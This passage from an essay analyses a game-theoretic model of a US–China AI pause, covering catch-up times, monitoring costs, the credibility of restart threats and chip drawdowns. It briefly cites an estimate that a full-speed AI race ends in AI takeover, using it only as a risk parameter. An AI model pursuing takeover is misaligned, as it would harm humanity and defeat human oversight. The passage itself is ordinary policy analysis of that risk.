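If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never sign at the baseline price, but they could at half that price. In an intermediate case, diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%. The follower catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5.

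A country that gets ahead by copying is therefore easier to hold to a pause than one that does its own research, because it loses its main source of progress when the leader stops. Since China's reliance on American AI is uncertain, the same seven-month gap in test scores could mean that China needs a year to pass a halted United States or only half that. Export controls add to the uncertainty because they slow Chinese research now but also push China to build its own chip industry.

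If the two countries are equally advanced, one that cheats moves ahead as soon as it starts, and monitoring cannot prevent that. So Gan asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured by how long a country would take to build it at full speed.

| Lead needed for a decisive advantage | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
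| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

The last row covers the model's whole period, from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts in every field. Equally matched rivals can therefore keep an agreement only if small leads do not matter much. That depends on *w* in the condition for a timely answer, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

Unequal prospects also shorten the agreement. If a race would give the leader 55% of control instead of half, the follower gets less out of the pause and is more tempted to break it. Cooperation then lasts until month 10.8, or until month 2.9 if the leader would win 60%.

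### Would the other side restart?

All these results assume that a country will start racing too if it catches its rival cheating. Davidson doubted that a government would actually destroy Plan A's data centres, and the same doubt applies here. In the baseline, the threat to race is credible because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

That depends on assuming a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The AI Futures Project uses a 75% chance that a full-speed race to top-expert AI would end in an AI takeover. Gan builds on that figure in simulations and puts the risk of a race between two countries at 80%. If the baseline used 80% instead of 40%, racing would be worth −0.2, and a government that discovered a breakout would rather wait and hope. Its rival could work this out in advance, so even perfect inspection would not deter a breakout.

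Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. In the simulation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the growth in chips ends cooperation at month 10.4. So no credible threat enforces the agreement for the first six months, and it then holds for about four.

Gan also runs the model with a lower danger, a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 28% in a race between two countries. The threat that enforces the pause is then credible from the first day. But there is less to gain from avoiding the race, so the agreement lasts only 0.1 months at the baseline price of monitoring, or 5.3 months at half that price. In the model, a pause fails if governments fear AI too much to carry out the threat or too little to pay for inspection. MIRI's treaty faces the first of these problems.

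Gan's game leaves out sanctions, sabotage and attacks on data centres, any of which a government could use against a rival it caught cheating. These responses would let a frightened government punish a breakout without joining a race it expected to be fatal, but using them against a nuclear power would also be dangerous.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The direction of the result is firmer, because in every variation Gan tries in which the follower or leader starts with some time to respond, that time gets shorter as chips accumulate.

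The model also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for three years overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6, because it has far more compute. So if all that mattered was who reached top-expert AI first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The dates apply only if the follower could use a temporary lead, for example to attack.

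Gan models the leader's breakout more crudely, fixing the follower's response time at twelve months throughout the pause. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The fixed response time is a serious gap in the model because the leader has most of the chips and might well be the side that cheats.

The benefit of pausing also depends on when the danger is assumed to end. With a 24-month pause, the risk of catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends when the first country reaches top-expert AI. If the danger lasts until both countries do, the risk is 79%, because the follower does less safety research and still has to reach that level.

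Finally, the game covers one round of decisions with no false alarms. Renewing the agreement regularly might make cooperation easier, since a side that cheated could lose the benefits of future rounds, while a false alarm could start a race between two countries that were both complying. The model also includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not what inspectors might reveal to an enemy, which some political scientists think is why arms control agreements are so rare.

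### What if both sides cut their chips?

In Gan's model, an agreement can hold for only a limited time because chips accumulate during the pause. A drawdown would shrink the stock of chips instead. The calculations below for that case are not in Gan's paper, but they use its simple formula and the same starting point: a six-month lead, *u* of about 3.9 and δ of about 13% a month.

If both countries cut their chips to a quarter, the square-root rule halves the speed of the follower's own research. That doubles *u* to about 7.8, and the catch-up time becomes

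ln(8.8) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 16 months,

up from twelve. Deeper cuts add less than one might expect. With a tenth of its chips, the follower needs about 19 or 20 months, and with a hundredth, about 28. Most of its progress at first comes from copying, which these cuts do not slow in the model.

Halving diffusion instead would also give about 16 months, and halving both would give 24. In reality, cutting chips would probably slow copying too, because a country needs compute to train a model on another's output. A drawdown that locked up weights and stopped publication would slow it further.

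More importantly, the time would stop shrinking. If neither side adds chips or finds better methods, the follower would still need 16 months after two years, compared with fewer than six under Gan's pause. At 16 months, the two governments could afford monitoring that cost 2.4 times the baseline price. They might need that margin, since Wiesner's curve implies that inspection has to improve as the permitted stocks shrink.

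But a drawdown is also worth less to each country than a pause, because each gives up AI it was already using. In Gan's baseline, pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing. If the lost services reduce that gain by more than about a quarter, the critical window rises above 16 months and the extra time is no longer enough to sustain the agreement.

The extra time also depends on the follower actually cutting its chips. *T** depends on the follower's own research, so the leader gains no time by giving up three quarters of its own chips. If the follower secretly keeps half its chips instead of a quarter, it needs 14 months, and if it keeps all of them, it needs twelve again. The leader then has to restart with the chips it has left. In this example, a leader with a quarter of its chips would still be faster than the follower, but one with less than about 4% would be slower, and the follower would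 overtake it after the restart. Deeper cuts therefore make the leader more dependent on finding hidden chips.

Even an honest drawdown could remove the extra time. Many agreements would set one ceiling for both countries, so the leader would retire its best models and come down to the follower's level. The gap *G* would then be zero, which makes *u* zero, and since ln(1) is zero, *T** would be zero however few chips anyone has. Halving the follower's research speed would not change this, because the follower would have no gap to close.

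Equal chip cuts could still help evenly matched rivals if a breakout needs a substantial lead to be decisive. A lead that takes six months to build with all their chips would take about twelve with a quarter of them, which is longer than the critical window. But a country that had secretly kept its old chips could build that lead in six months, too fast for the baseline agreement to deter it, while its rival restarted at half speed.
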